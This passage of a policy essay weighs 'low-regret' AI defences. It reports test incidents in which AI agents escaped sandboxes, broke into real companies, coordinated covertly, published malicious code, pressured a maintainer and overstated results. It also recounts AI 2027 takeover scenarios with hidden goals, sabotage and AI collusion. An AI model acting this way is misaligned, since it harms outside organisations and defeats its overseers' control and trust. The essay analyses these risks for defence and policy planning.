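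Shared blind spots can also cause many organisations to fail at once. Suppose an attacker targets 200 hospitals, each with a detector that has a 10% chance of missing the attack. If the detectors fail independently, about 20 hospitals will need help. If all 200 use the same detector, there is a 90% chance that no hospital needs help and a 10% chance that all of them do. The average number of victims is 20 in both cases, but 200 victims at once would wait a long time for specialist recovery teams.

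### Tools that help both sides

A model that can find a weakness for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes hackers who got Claude to do much of their work by presenting it as security testing. The suppliers' filters failed in opposite ways, letting these hackers through and blocking Hugging Face's staff. Making the filters looser or stricter would help or hinder both groups alike, so vetting users is a better solution, despite its drawbacks.

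Claude also exaggerated what it had achieved, so the hackers had to check its work. Defenders need to check their AI tools' work too, because a company may stop looking for an intruder if a tool wrongly reports that the intruder has been removed.

### When models under test broke into real companies

A capable security tool can also go beyond its task without any attacker directing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents found a way out and looked for the answers to their test on other companies' systems. They also left messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been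 solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

Other developers had similar incidents. Several happened through the same outside testing company, Irregular, which had unintentionally left internet access on, so one supplier's mistakes became a common cause of failure across much of the industry. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to incidents with other developers' models. CBS News covers Meta's case in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

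Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in tests by one partner. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic first said that its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but after a closer study it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary. In a re-creation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

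AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

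These were hacking tests with many of the usual safeguards turned off, so they don't show how often an ordinary defensive product would misbehave. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT setup. That is less reassuring for security teams than for other users, because security teams are the most likely to ask for models with fewer filters.

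The developers have since made their tests harder to escape and easier to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of protection. Anthropic now asks testers to check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor each run live. OpenAI is isolating its test systems more strictly and requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning. Its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but they were not running on the tests involved. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also review its procedures for outside testing. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter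 limits on internet access.

### How to keep the dependency small

The cheapest protection is to give an AI defence tool few permissions. A tool that only reads a copy of the logs can give bad advice, but it can't shut down a hospital's systems. If it also needs to disconnect machines, it can use an account that permits only that. It should never be able to delete backups, change its own permissions or turn off the logging of its actions.

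A second AI supplier protects against outages, price rises and loss of access. If two services are each down 1.05% of the time, or about 92 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about one hour a year. The gain is smaller if both services rent computers from the same cloud company. The second model could be one that the organisation runs itself. Either way, staff should test it on real attack logs before they need it, because Hugging Face discovered only during an emergency that its first choice would not work.

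Simple checks that don't use AI are valuable because arguments can't change their results. A fixed rule can alert staff whenever anyone deletes a backup, however good the stated reason. At AISI, an alert about unusual network traffic exposed the misbehaving agents.

Managers can increase the tool's authority in stages. At first it only makes recommendations, and staff record how often those are right. It might then take actions that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting one laptop for an hour. A decision to shut down patient records should stay with a named person whom the tool can reach at night. A fifteen-minute wait for approval is tolerable in a six-hour attack, but a wait until Monday is not. Many firms are not ready to give a tool this much authority. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing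 autonomous agents.

Staff who use AI for defence need practice working without it, since people lose skills they don't use. A company could switch the AI tool off for a day twice a year, replay an old attack, and measure how long staff take to find it.

These precautions make up most of an exit plan, which sets out how the organisation would protect itself if it suddenly lost the tool. As part of the plan, the organisation should also keep logs and detection rules in a format that other products can read, avoid long contracts, and specify who may switch the tool off.

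### The cost of going without

Supporters of AI defence reply that refusing it is also risky. Attackers will use AI whatever defenders do, and a company that gives up AI to avoid possible outages may be accepting a near-certain delay in every investigation. Similarly, one of Fist and colleagues' criteria for a low-regret policy measure is that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. Noam also concludes that the practical remedy for hostile AI is friendly AI, combined with spare capacity and a human-controlled "kill switch".

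Relying on people instead of AI also has weaknesses. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant it was. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors about flawed training tasks.

The reply is convincing for tools that read and sort alerts, which provide much of the gain in speed and need few permissions. It is weaker for tools that act on their own. Jackson expects accidents with AI agents to be inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another, and proposes judging AI by the benefit that remains after subtracting the losses from these accidents. By that standard, many organisations should use AI widely to detect attacks and much more cautiously to respond to them.

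### The four questions

In future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, AI defence probably pays for itself at organisations with more alerts than their staff can read. A small clinic should spend first on patches, backups and secure logins. AISI says that standard security practice remains the most effective response to incidents like the one it reported.

AI defence can do serious harm in futures other than the one it was planned for, and how much depends largely on the exit plan. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool costs $100,000 a year and an exit plan costs another $30,000 a year. A serious failure, such as loss of access during an attack, would cost $2 million without the plan and $500,000 with it.

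| Future | Losses prevented per year | Yearly chance of serious failure | Net benefit without plan | Net benefit with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI adds little | $250,000 | 1% | $130,000 | $115,000 |
| B: misuse is widespread | $1 million | 5% | $800,000 | $845,000 |
| C: AI accidents are frequent | $250,000 | 30% | −$450,000 | −$30,000 |

The tool is low-regret only with the plan, which keeps the tool's possible loss in future C small compared with its gain in future B. The plan is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a serious failure is above 2%.

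An organisation that uses AI for defence pays for the tool and gets most of the protection, but other people share the risks. For example, Hugging Face had to clean up after a test run by OpenAI. Each hospital may also have good reason to buy the most popular detector, even though the country would be safer if hospitals used several different ones. Regulators could at least find out how many essential services depend on the same model.

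An organisation can cancel a subscription to an AI defence tool within months, but it may need years to replace analysts it has dismissed. It should therefore test its exit plan before it reduces its staff.

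## Whether hardening helps against a superintelligent takeover

In future D, a superintelligent AI attempts a takeover, and people may be unable to switch it off. Some think that patches, clean air and similar defences would be useless against it, while others think they could stop it from winning. They disagree mostly about how far ahead the AI would be of everyone else, including other AIs.

### The takeover in *AI 2027*

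*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed description of a takeover, is a forecast written as a story with two endings. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match people at most mental work, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the worse ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has an AI called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's training has rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, so its goals differ from the company's. It keeps doing useful work and doesn't try to escape, but it hides its goals and designs its successor to serve them instead of OpenBrain's. By December OpenBrain has a superintelligence, which the company's leaders and the US government trust.

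By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and is covering the land with factories and solar panels. When people get in its way, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. These spread silently until almost everyone is infected, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

For most of this scenario the AI doesn't need to break in, because people give it access and authority. Patches and strong logins don't keep out an AI that the owner has made an administrator. Only the final attack has to overcome the defences of people who would resist it.

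### Buterin's objection

Buterin (2025), who also opposes concentrating power to prevent disasters, thinks the attack could easily fail. In *My response to AI 2027*, he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

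Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant tests that prompt infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. With these measures, that person would infect at most about one other, so outbreaks would struggle to grow. Constant genetic sequencing would also make it hard for a silent virus to reach everyone unnoticed.

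These are rough guesses about future technology. Ultraviolet lamps came close to a fourfold reduction only in their best trials. Buterin also concedes that his measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could kill everyone suddenly.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in cybersecurity. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find many flaws, but if developers have one too, they can find the flaws before releasing the software. Some bugs will remain in unimportant programs, or where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do. He thinks neither problem applies to the software that keeps people alive. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs can't write that software securely, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes. So far, the backlog from Project Glasswing suggests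 that finding flaws is much easier than getting them fixed.

The AI might instead persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Even if this AI were slightly less capable than the persuader, it could still warn its owner about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. If time is short, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers, whose decisions matter most.

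All this depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would easily win a war against it. He still favours slowing the development of superintelligence and making AI systems safer.

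### Routes nobody has thought of

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, and several other researchers discussed Buterin's essay in the comments on a repost. Abram Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better way to kill people than any that humans can think of. Showing that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion could each fail therefore doesn't show that the AI would fail.

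In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the central difficulty is that a superhuman AI might use strategies that people couldn't have invented, or couldn't recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. People can't block the first kind in advance, and monitoring won't catch the second kind in time.

Carlsmith thinks defenders would probably need superhuman help to stop a superintelligent agent, but he doesn't think it has to come from another superintelligent agent, as some people conclude. Defending with such agents would create the risk that they join forces with the attacker and take over themselves. Defenders might instead combine the work of many weaker or more specialised AIs that they have good reason to trust. If the only available helpers might secretly side with the attacker, he calls relying on them "extremely dicey", because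 they could collude in ways that people can't detect. He is very sceptical of any safety plan that requires blocking every option open to a full superintelligence.

### Who would build the defences

Demski also pointed out that AIs would design the defences in this scenario, and that the best AIs are all on the same side. Those AIs could fail to invent a crucial defence, or deliberately produce a poor version. Kokotajlo's (2025) *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* makes a similar objection to the loyal personal assistants, because in the worse ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

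Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, thought sabotage would be risky for the AI. The company could ask it for the 50 most promising defence projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, staff would have a reason to investigate and retrain it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that staff would never agree on whether this was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't go to that much effort.

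Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone would build the defences in time even without sabotage. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. People have neglected many precautions against ordinary disasters, which supports his doubt.

### How many rivals, and how far behind

Buterin's defences need at least one capable AI that isn't working with the attacker. Demski thought this would take a world with many more independent powers than *AI 2027* describes. Even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

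Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI. He expects that making it trustworthy would delay that company by more than three months. Secure networks wouldn't be enough either. France, for example, might keep its power grid running and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

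Davidson replied that a takeover also needs factories, robots and other equipment that take years to build, so defenders who were six months behind might still be in time. How much the delay matters probably depends on the type of defence. Six months matters little for air filters that take three years to install, but it could decide which of two programs finds a software flaw first.

Having several rival AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs cooperated against them. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, thought misaligned AIs (those whose goals conflict with their developers') might jointly overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that people could offer one of the AIs a reward for exposing the others, and use courts and contracts to make the offer believable. Finnveden supported trying this but doubted people would offer enough. Thane Ruthenis thought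 any such deal would be worthless because people couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence.

### A model of the time hardening buys

Between these positions is the view that hardening is a stopgap. It may not stop a superintelligence, but it could delay the point at which an AI can take over by months or years. Suppose a defence multiplies the capability an attacker needs by k, and attackers' capability doubles every d months. If attackers were just about to succeed, the defence buys

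d × log2(k) months.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, making attacks four times as difficult would delay them by two doublings, or about ten months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, which gives a scale for "four times as difficult". If task length means the time a skilled person would need, a fourfold increase turns a ten-hour break-in into a forty-hour one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for task length of eight months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so the defence would delay a break-in by 16 months at the slower rate and about nine at the faster one.

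Hardening also takes time. In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, leaving the United States about four months to prepare. Suppose such models are barely capable enough to break into an unprotected system, and the fourfold defence takes nine months to install, starting in August. The system is exposed for five months before the defence is ready. Attackers overcome the defence 14 months after August, so it protects the system for five months instead of ten.

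So far, the model assumes that defenders improve their systems once and then stop, which is close to the assumption Buterin criticises. If the difficulty of an attack also doubles every h months, attackers starting a factor of k behind catch up after

log2(k) / (1/d − 1/h) months,

provided h is longer than d. Otherwise they never catch up. With k at 4 and d at five months, the results are:

| Difficulty of attack doubles | Attackers catch up after |
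|---|---|
| Never | 10 months |
| Every 10 months | 20 months |
| Every 6 months | 5 years |
| Every 5 months or faster | Never |

Buterin thinks AI could help defenders reach the bottom row. Kokotajlo and Demski think that in *AI 2027* the attacker would control h, because it and its allies would build the defences. To keep pace with a five-month doubling time, defenders would have to make attacks more than five times as difficult every year. Few organisations are likely to manage this with their current staff and budgets.

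### What the model leaves out

An attacker can go around a hardened system. If persuading an administrator was already as easy as hacking the network, making the network four times harder to hack does not delay the attacker. If persuasion was twice as difficult, it delays the attacker by five months instead of ten, because the attacker then switches to persuasion. The same applies to routes nobody has thought of, but nobody can estimate their difficulty.

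Capability may also jump. If a new model is eight times as capable as the last one, it outpaces a fourfold improvement in defence as soon as it arrives. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its earlier trends, but says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster one. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, denies that the latest models' performance reflects a sudden jump. Either way, a few months of data only weakly support a forecast several years ahead.

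The greatest uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. If attack skills improved at the same rate, the ten months would shrink to about six days, so hardening would provide the least extra time in the scenario where people would need it most.

The value of the extra time also depends on what people do with it. They could test AI systems more thoroughly, negotiate an international agreement, or work out how to build an AI that shares their goals. IFP suggests that better resilience could raise the level of risk at which governments would need to slow down automated AI research. But if developers respond to stronger defences by moving faster, they could use up the extra time without reducing the risk.

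### A misaligned system near human level

Hardening is most useful against an AI that is roughly as capable as skilled people. Such an AI might steal logins, rent computers with stolen money, or trick someone into running a copy of it. Phishing-resistant login, limited permissions and call-backs make each of these harder. The AI agents that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 showed that AI systems can exploit ordinary weaknesses without a human attacker, though they were not attempting a takeover.

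A system at this level might attack even when its chances are poor, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it within months. A failed attempt could warn people before a more capable system tries.

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to help people improve their defences but can't overpower humanity given the defences already in place. He is most optimistic about restricting what AIs can do at this stage. Developers can test the restrictions safely. If an escape would take five steps, a test team can attempt each step separately without completing the escape.

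General defences don't provide a way to find and stop an AI running on somebody else's computers. Anthropic acknowledges that society's plans for loss of control are "less mature" than those for biological and cyber threats. It suggests developing ways to detect and respond to AI systems outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. These proposals still need research, so a government couldn't simply buy them.

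### A superhuman system with rivals

When a superhuman AI has capable rivals, hardening can affect whether it attacks. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and cooperating with people is worth 20. An AI that cares only about its average result will attack if its chance of success is above 20%. Defences that cut the chance from 25% to 15% would change its decision, although a takeover would still be possible. Raising the value of cooperation to 30 points would also deter an AI with a 25% chance, if it believed the offer. Carlsmith also argues that restrictions don't have to be perfect to change an AI's incentives.

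AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores such a case in a variation on *AI 2027* where two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. It later spreads copies around the world, and more than a dozen governments agree to use them. Many put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. In countries that refuse, it hacks the military software.

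Even so, the two hostile AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They make a deal with a third AI, which is loyal to the United States, and leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe.

Better defences might have improved those terms. The hostile AIs' bargaining power came mainly from the number of people they could kill with biological and conventional weapons, so respirators, clean air and secure military software would have weakened their threat. But hardening could have done little about the governments that willingly gave Agent-4 control of their weapons. The story illustrates how a negotiation could work, but it is not evidence that one would happen. Kokotajlo himself thought its events were somewhat too fast and too optimistic.

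Hardening is valuable but unreliable against a superhuman AI that has rivals. It helps more if the rival AIs are loyal to people or distrust one another, and much less if they all cooperate against humanity. Governments can make hardening more reliable by buying defences from independent suppliers and keeping some defences that don't use AI.

### A system far beyond all others

If one AI is far more capable than every person, institution and other AI combined, the defences described so far would probably be almost useless against it. It could avoid them, persuade people to remove them, or wait until it controlled the companies that maintain them. They might delay it briefly, but that would help little if nobody could then stop it.

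Buterin largely accepts this. He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about how likely an AI with no serious rivals is than about whether a filter or a firewall could stop it. Buterin thinks people can still influence that likelihood, and compares the leading AI's power over everyone else to "a knob" they can adjust.

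They also agree that building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be benevolent is dangerous. Buterin wants advanced AI spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, while Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate its development together. Preventing any AI from getting that far ahead probably matters more than anything defenders could do afterward.

### Regret and the money for alignment work

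Hardening can still be worthwhile even if it achieves nothing against an AI with no rivals. If every option leads to the same takeover, the only regret from hardening is any part of its cost not yet recovered by then. The defences would still be useful in all the futures where no such AI appears.

The answer changes if one of the options is alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Suppose a grant could pay for either hardening or alignment research. A takeover would be a loss of 1,000 points, hardening can't prevent it, and the research would reduce its probability by one percentage point. In a future where developers are about to build an AI with no rivals, the research is worth 10 points on average and hardening is worth nothing. Choosing hardening then has a regret of 10, which is more than the largest regret of doing nothing in the earlier worked example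 (9).

Whether hardening competes with alignment research depends on whose resources are being spent. A water company that stops replacing old controllers is unlikely to give the savings to alignment researchers, and its engineers couldn't easily do that research. A charity that funds AI safety does have to choose between the two, as does an AI company dividing its staff and computing power. IFP proposes that if automated AI research becomes too risky, companies should move resources from it to other work, including model safety and society's resilience. Model safety and resilience would then compete for the same people and computers.

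Political attention is also limited. If a government passes a law on backups and patches and decides that it has dealt with AI risk, the law could do harm in future D, even though backups and patches are harmless in themselves. Ministers can reduce this danger by justifying the law as protection against ransomware, fires and faulty updates, and by setting a separate budget for alignment research.

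## What current policy lists call low-regret, and what the label leaves out

Officials often find defences such as early warning and faster patches in long lists of AI policy proposals. Several organisations that drew up such lists in 2025 and 2026 call their proposals "low-regret" or "no-regret", or argue that many of them are worth adopting however AI develops. Some of the measures fit that description well, but the value of others depends on AI developing in a particular way.

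### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems help to develop better AI. In response, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 "low-regret" recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP. They want to insure against sudden jumps in AI capability, which could leave defenders no time to prepare, make AI systems harder to control, or give one company too much power. They also worry that a political backlash could produce crude laws, such as a ban on new data centres.

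Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that meet five criteria. Each measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
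4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is the closest to the planners' test, under which a measure's benefits must at least equal its full costs in every future. But the criterion is much weaker because of the word "or". It can be met by a cheap measure that achieves nothing in future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, or by an expensive measure whose benefits are clear but smaller than its cost. None of the criteria covers what else the same money could achieve.

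The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas:

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
| State capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, CAISI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for rapid gains in capability |
| Verification | 6 | Prizes for ways to check how others use their AI chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Early warning of new pathogens |
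| Competition with China | 7 | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

Pathogen early warning is easy to defend as low-regret because natural epidemics alone may justify it. Equipment for verifying that a rival country is keeping an AI agreement, by contrast, has little use unless somebody wants such an agreement. Developing it is still inexpensive, since by IFP's account barely 50 people in the world work on the problem, and an ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. A government could reasonably pay that much even if it thought an agreement unlikely.

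The area on competition with China also includes faster permits for power lines and special zones for data centres. New power lines have many uses, but some would go unused if the data centres were never built. IFP recognises this risk and proposes that developers pay into an insurance pool to protect other electricity customers.

IFP prices several items but not the chip controls. It is a think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress, so it has its own interest in easier permits and wider use of AI. It had also proposed the $84 million budget for CAISI before this report.

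The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also stretches the label. Its "robust" policy options range from AI-powered cyber defence to a more unified single market and tax systems that can survive job losses from AI. Each may be a good idea, but trusting the label on cyber defence is no reason to trust it on tax reform.

### Anthropic's resilience measures

The second half of Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes measures to protect society against biological and cyber attacks, regardless of which AI model, if any, the attackers used. Anthropic argues that governments can't wait for a crisis because stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to build. It describes many of its recommendations as worth making "regardless of how AI develops", which is a more modest claim than calling the whole list no-regret. But it doesn't say which ones, and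 it gives no costs.

Anthropic sells AI models, and some of the measures it proposes would help it sell them. It wants governments to promote AI tools that detect and remove intruders, pay for AI tools that write patches, and fund partnerships between AI developers and biodefence institutions. It also wants legal protection for developers that share information with one another. Public spending on resilience moves part of the cost of AI's dangers from developers to taxpayers.

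Other parts of the framework would cost Anthropic money. The first half would require large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators, and pay penalties that rise with global revenue if they break the rules. An AI company also gains little from stockpiles of respirators. Officials should therefore be most careful with the measures that would increase demand for AI, and get estimates of their costs and benefits from someone who doesn't sell AI.

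### RAND's no-regret steps and the AGI Rideout

The research organisation RAND uses "no-regret" in more than one way. *Planning and Preparedness* asks which investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materialises, which is close to what climate planners mean by the term. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible national strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" as a foundation for a full strategy. It is mainly concerned with productivity and national power, so the regret here would be that a country had prepared badly for an economic and geopolitical contest.

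In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way to insure against conflict between states. They fear that governments will race recklessly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, in the belief that the first to build it will keep a lasting advantage. Their strategy, which draws on the Cold War, is to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

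The resilience half has some value in future A, since data centres also suffer power cuts and equipment faults. New military systems are harder to justify there because they are expensive and a rival may see them as preparations to attack. Frelinger and Mueller's summary includes no cost estimate for either half. RAND does much of its research for the US government, including the armed forces, so its lists will naturally give more space to national security than to measures such as helping older people use passkeys.

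### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) worry that an unprepared government might fail to act in an emergency, or panic and regulate badly. They would avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing the government to regulate later. Their proposals include confidential reports from AI developers, whistleblower protection, better security at AI companies, and faster hiring of experts.

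They also want rules that officials can update quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the best reasoning systems of the time.

Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. One reporting rule, which the US government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. But Winter and Bullock also call for "almost unlimited" public money, effort and political capital, and would accept even a 95% chance of wasting the money. If AI progress levelled off, most of the measures would be unnecessary.

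By that account, much of the spending fails the planners' test in future A. A modest version is still low-regret, because a government that funds an agency at $100 million a year loses little if nothing happens, but unlimited spending is not low-regret. If a government spent $10 billion a year for ten years and had a 5% chance of needing the result, the result would have to be worth $2 trillion when needed for the government to break even. It might be, given the stakes, but the government would have to show that the last billion dollars still bought something useful.

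Winter directs LawAI, an institute that studies the law of AI, and Bullock is a senior research fellow there. Both have a professional interest in governments taking the subject seriously, as does nearly everyone who writes about it.

### Do chip export controls pass the test?

US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. China narrows the gap by buying approved American chips, smuggling others, using front companies to order from foreign factories, and renting computing power abroad.

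IFP attributes a lead of about eight months in AI capability to the tenfold advantage. It wants Congress to ban the most important chipmaking machines throughout China, write the limits on advanced chips into law, and require technology that verifies each chip's location. These measures could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add another seven months, by an industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. The current eight months and the estimated seven total fifteen, so the controls and everything else would have to add at least nine more.

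The main argument for the controls is that they would gain time. Defenders could repair more systems before Chinese organisations had equally capable models. American companies would have time to move some computing power from automated research to safety, and American diplomats would have more to bargain with.

One objection to chip export controls is their direct cost. After the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after the US tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have important electronic and military uses. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

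IFP points out that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American organisations. While the shortage lasts, chipmakers can sell most of their output elsewhere. But if AI disappoints commercially, the shortage will end. Losing sales to China will then cost chipmakers more, and the American lead in AI will be worth less.

A second criticism concerns the value of the lead itself. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which case a few months at the frontier matter less. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that strategies that assume frontier breakthroughs are hard to copy will waste resources if the breakthroughs turn out to be easy to copy. IFP itself notes that training may be getting at least ten times as efficient each year, which means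 dangerous capabilities will eventually spread anyway.

A longer lead may also be dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries about what the United States or China might do if it feared the other was close to superintelligence, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Controls designed to put China two years behind could make that fear worse.

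| Future | What tighter controls might gain | What they might cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI adds little to today's threats | A commercial or military advantage for the United States | Lost sales, retaliation, disputes with allies |
| B: misuse is widespread | Extra months to repair systems | The same, with no gain if defenders waste the time |
| C: AI accidents are frequent | Room for American companies to be more careful | More accidents if they use the lead to go faster |
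| D: a superintelligent AI attempts a takeover | More time for alignment work | Fewer capable rivals to a leading American AI |

Tighter controls therefore don't qualify as no-regret. To qualify in future A, they would need to bring commercial or military gains that outweigh the losses to chipmakers, allies and Chinese users, and IFP estimates neither the gains nor the losses. They are also hard to call low-regret, because the possible losses aren't small. They could still be a good bet for someone who thinks that future B is likely and that defenders would use the extra months well.

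The controls also fit poorly with IFP's own criteria. A ban on advanced chips affects Chinese hospitals as well as laboratories doing dangerous research, and it slows the spread of existing AI in China. It disadvantages even cautious Chinese companies. The criteria are easier to meet if only the effects on Americans and their allies count.

Some parts of the package are easier to defend. Verifying where chips are could reduce smuggling, and IFP expects it to allow more exports to friendly countries. Officials can also lift a sales ban within days, though they can't undo the investment Chinese companies have made in response.

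### What climate researchers found behind the label

Preston and colleagues measured how often climate researchers question the no-regret idea. They searched for documents from 2003 to 2012 that used phrases such as "no regrets", "low regrets" and "win-win", and classified the relevant passage in each. Of 108 documents, 71 endorsed the approach and 3 criticised it. The other 34 took no clear position or were about something else. These counts are good evidence that few authors questioned the idea, but they don't measure how well the policies worked.

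Preston and colleagues doubted that truly no-regret options exist. They argued that a planner who uses the label has to assume that people broadly agree on the measure and that its side effects and lost opportunities are acceptable. They also complained that authors are vague about whose regret they mean, as with the chip controls. Their doubt seems too strong for measures such as a call-back before an unusual payment, but it is a fair warning about whole national programmes.

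*Adaptation Policy* (Nature Climate Change, 2015) describes a survey by Lisa Dilling and colleagues of more than 150 works on climate adaptation. They counted a policy as no-regret if people considered it worthwhile regardless of climate change. Many policies made communities safer from the present climate but sometimes left them more vulnerable in other ways. In Ghana, for example, people whose farming and fishing were at risk began producing charcoal for extra income, which degraded the forest over time and put their communities in greater danger. Dilling and colleagues want planners to judge such policies as parts of a connected system.

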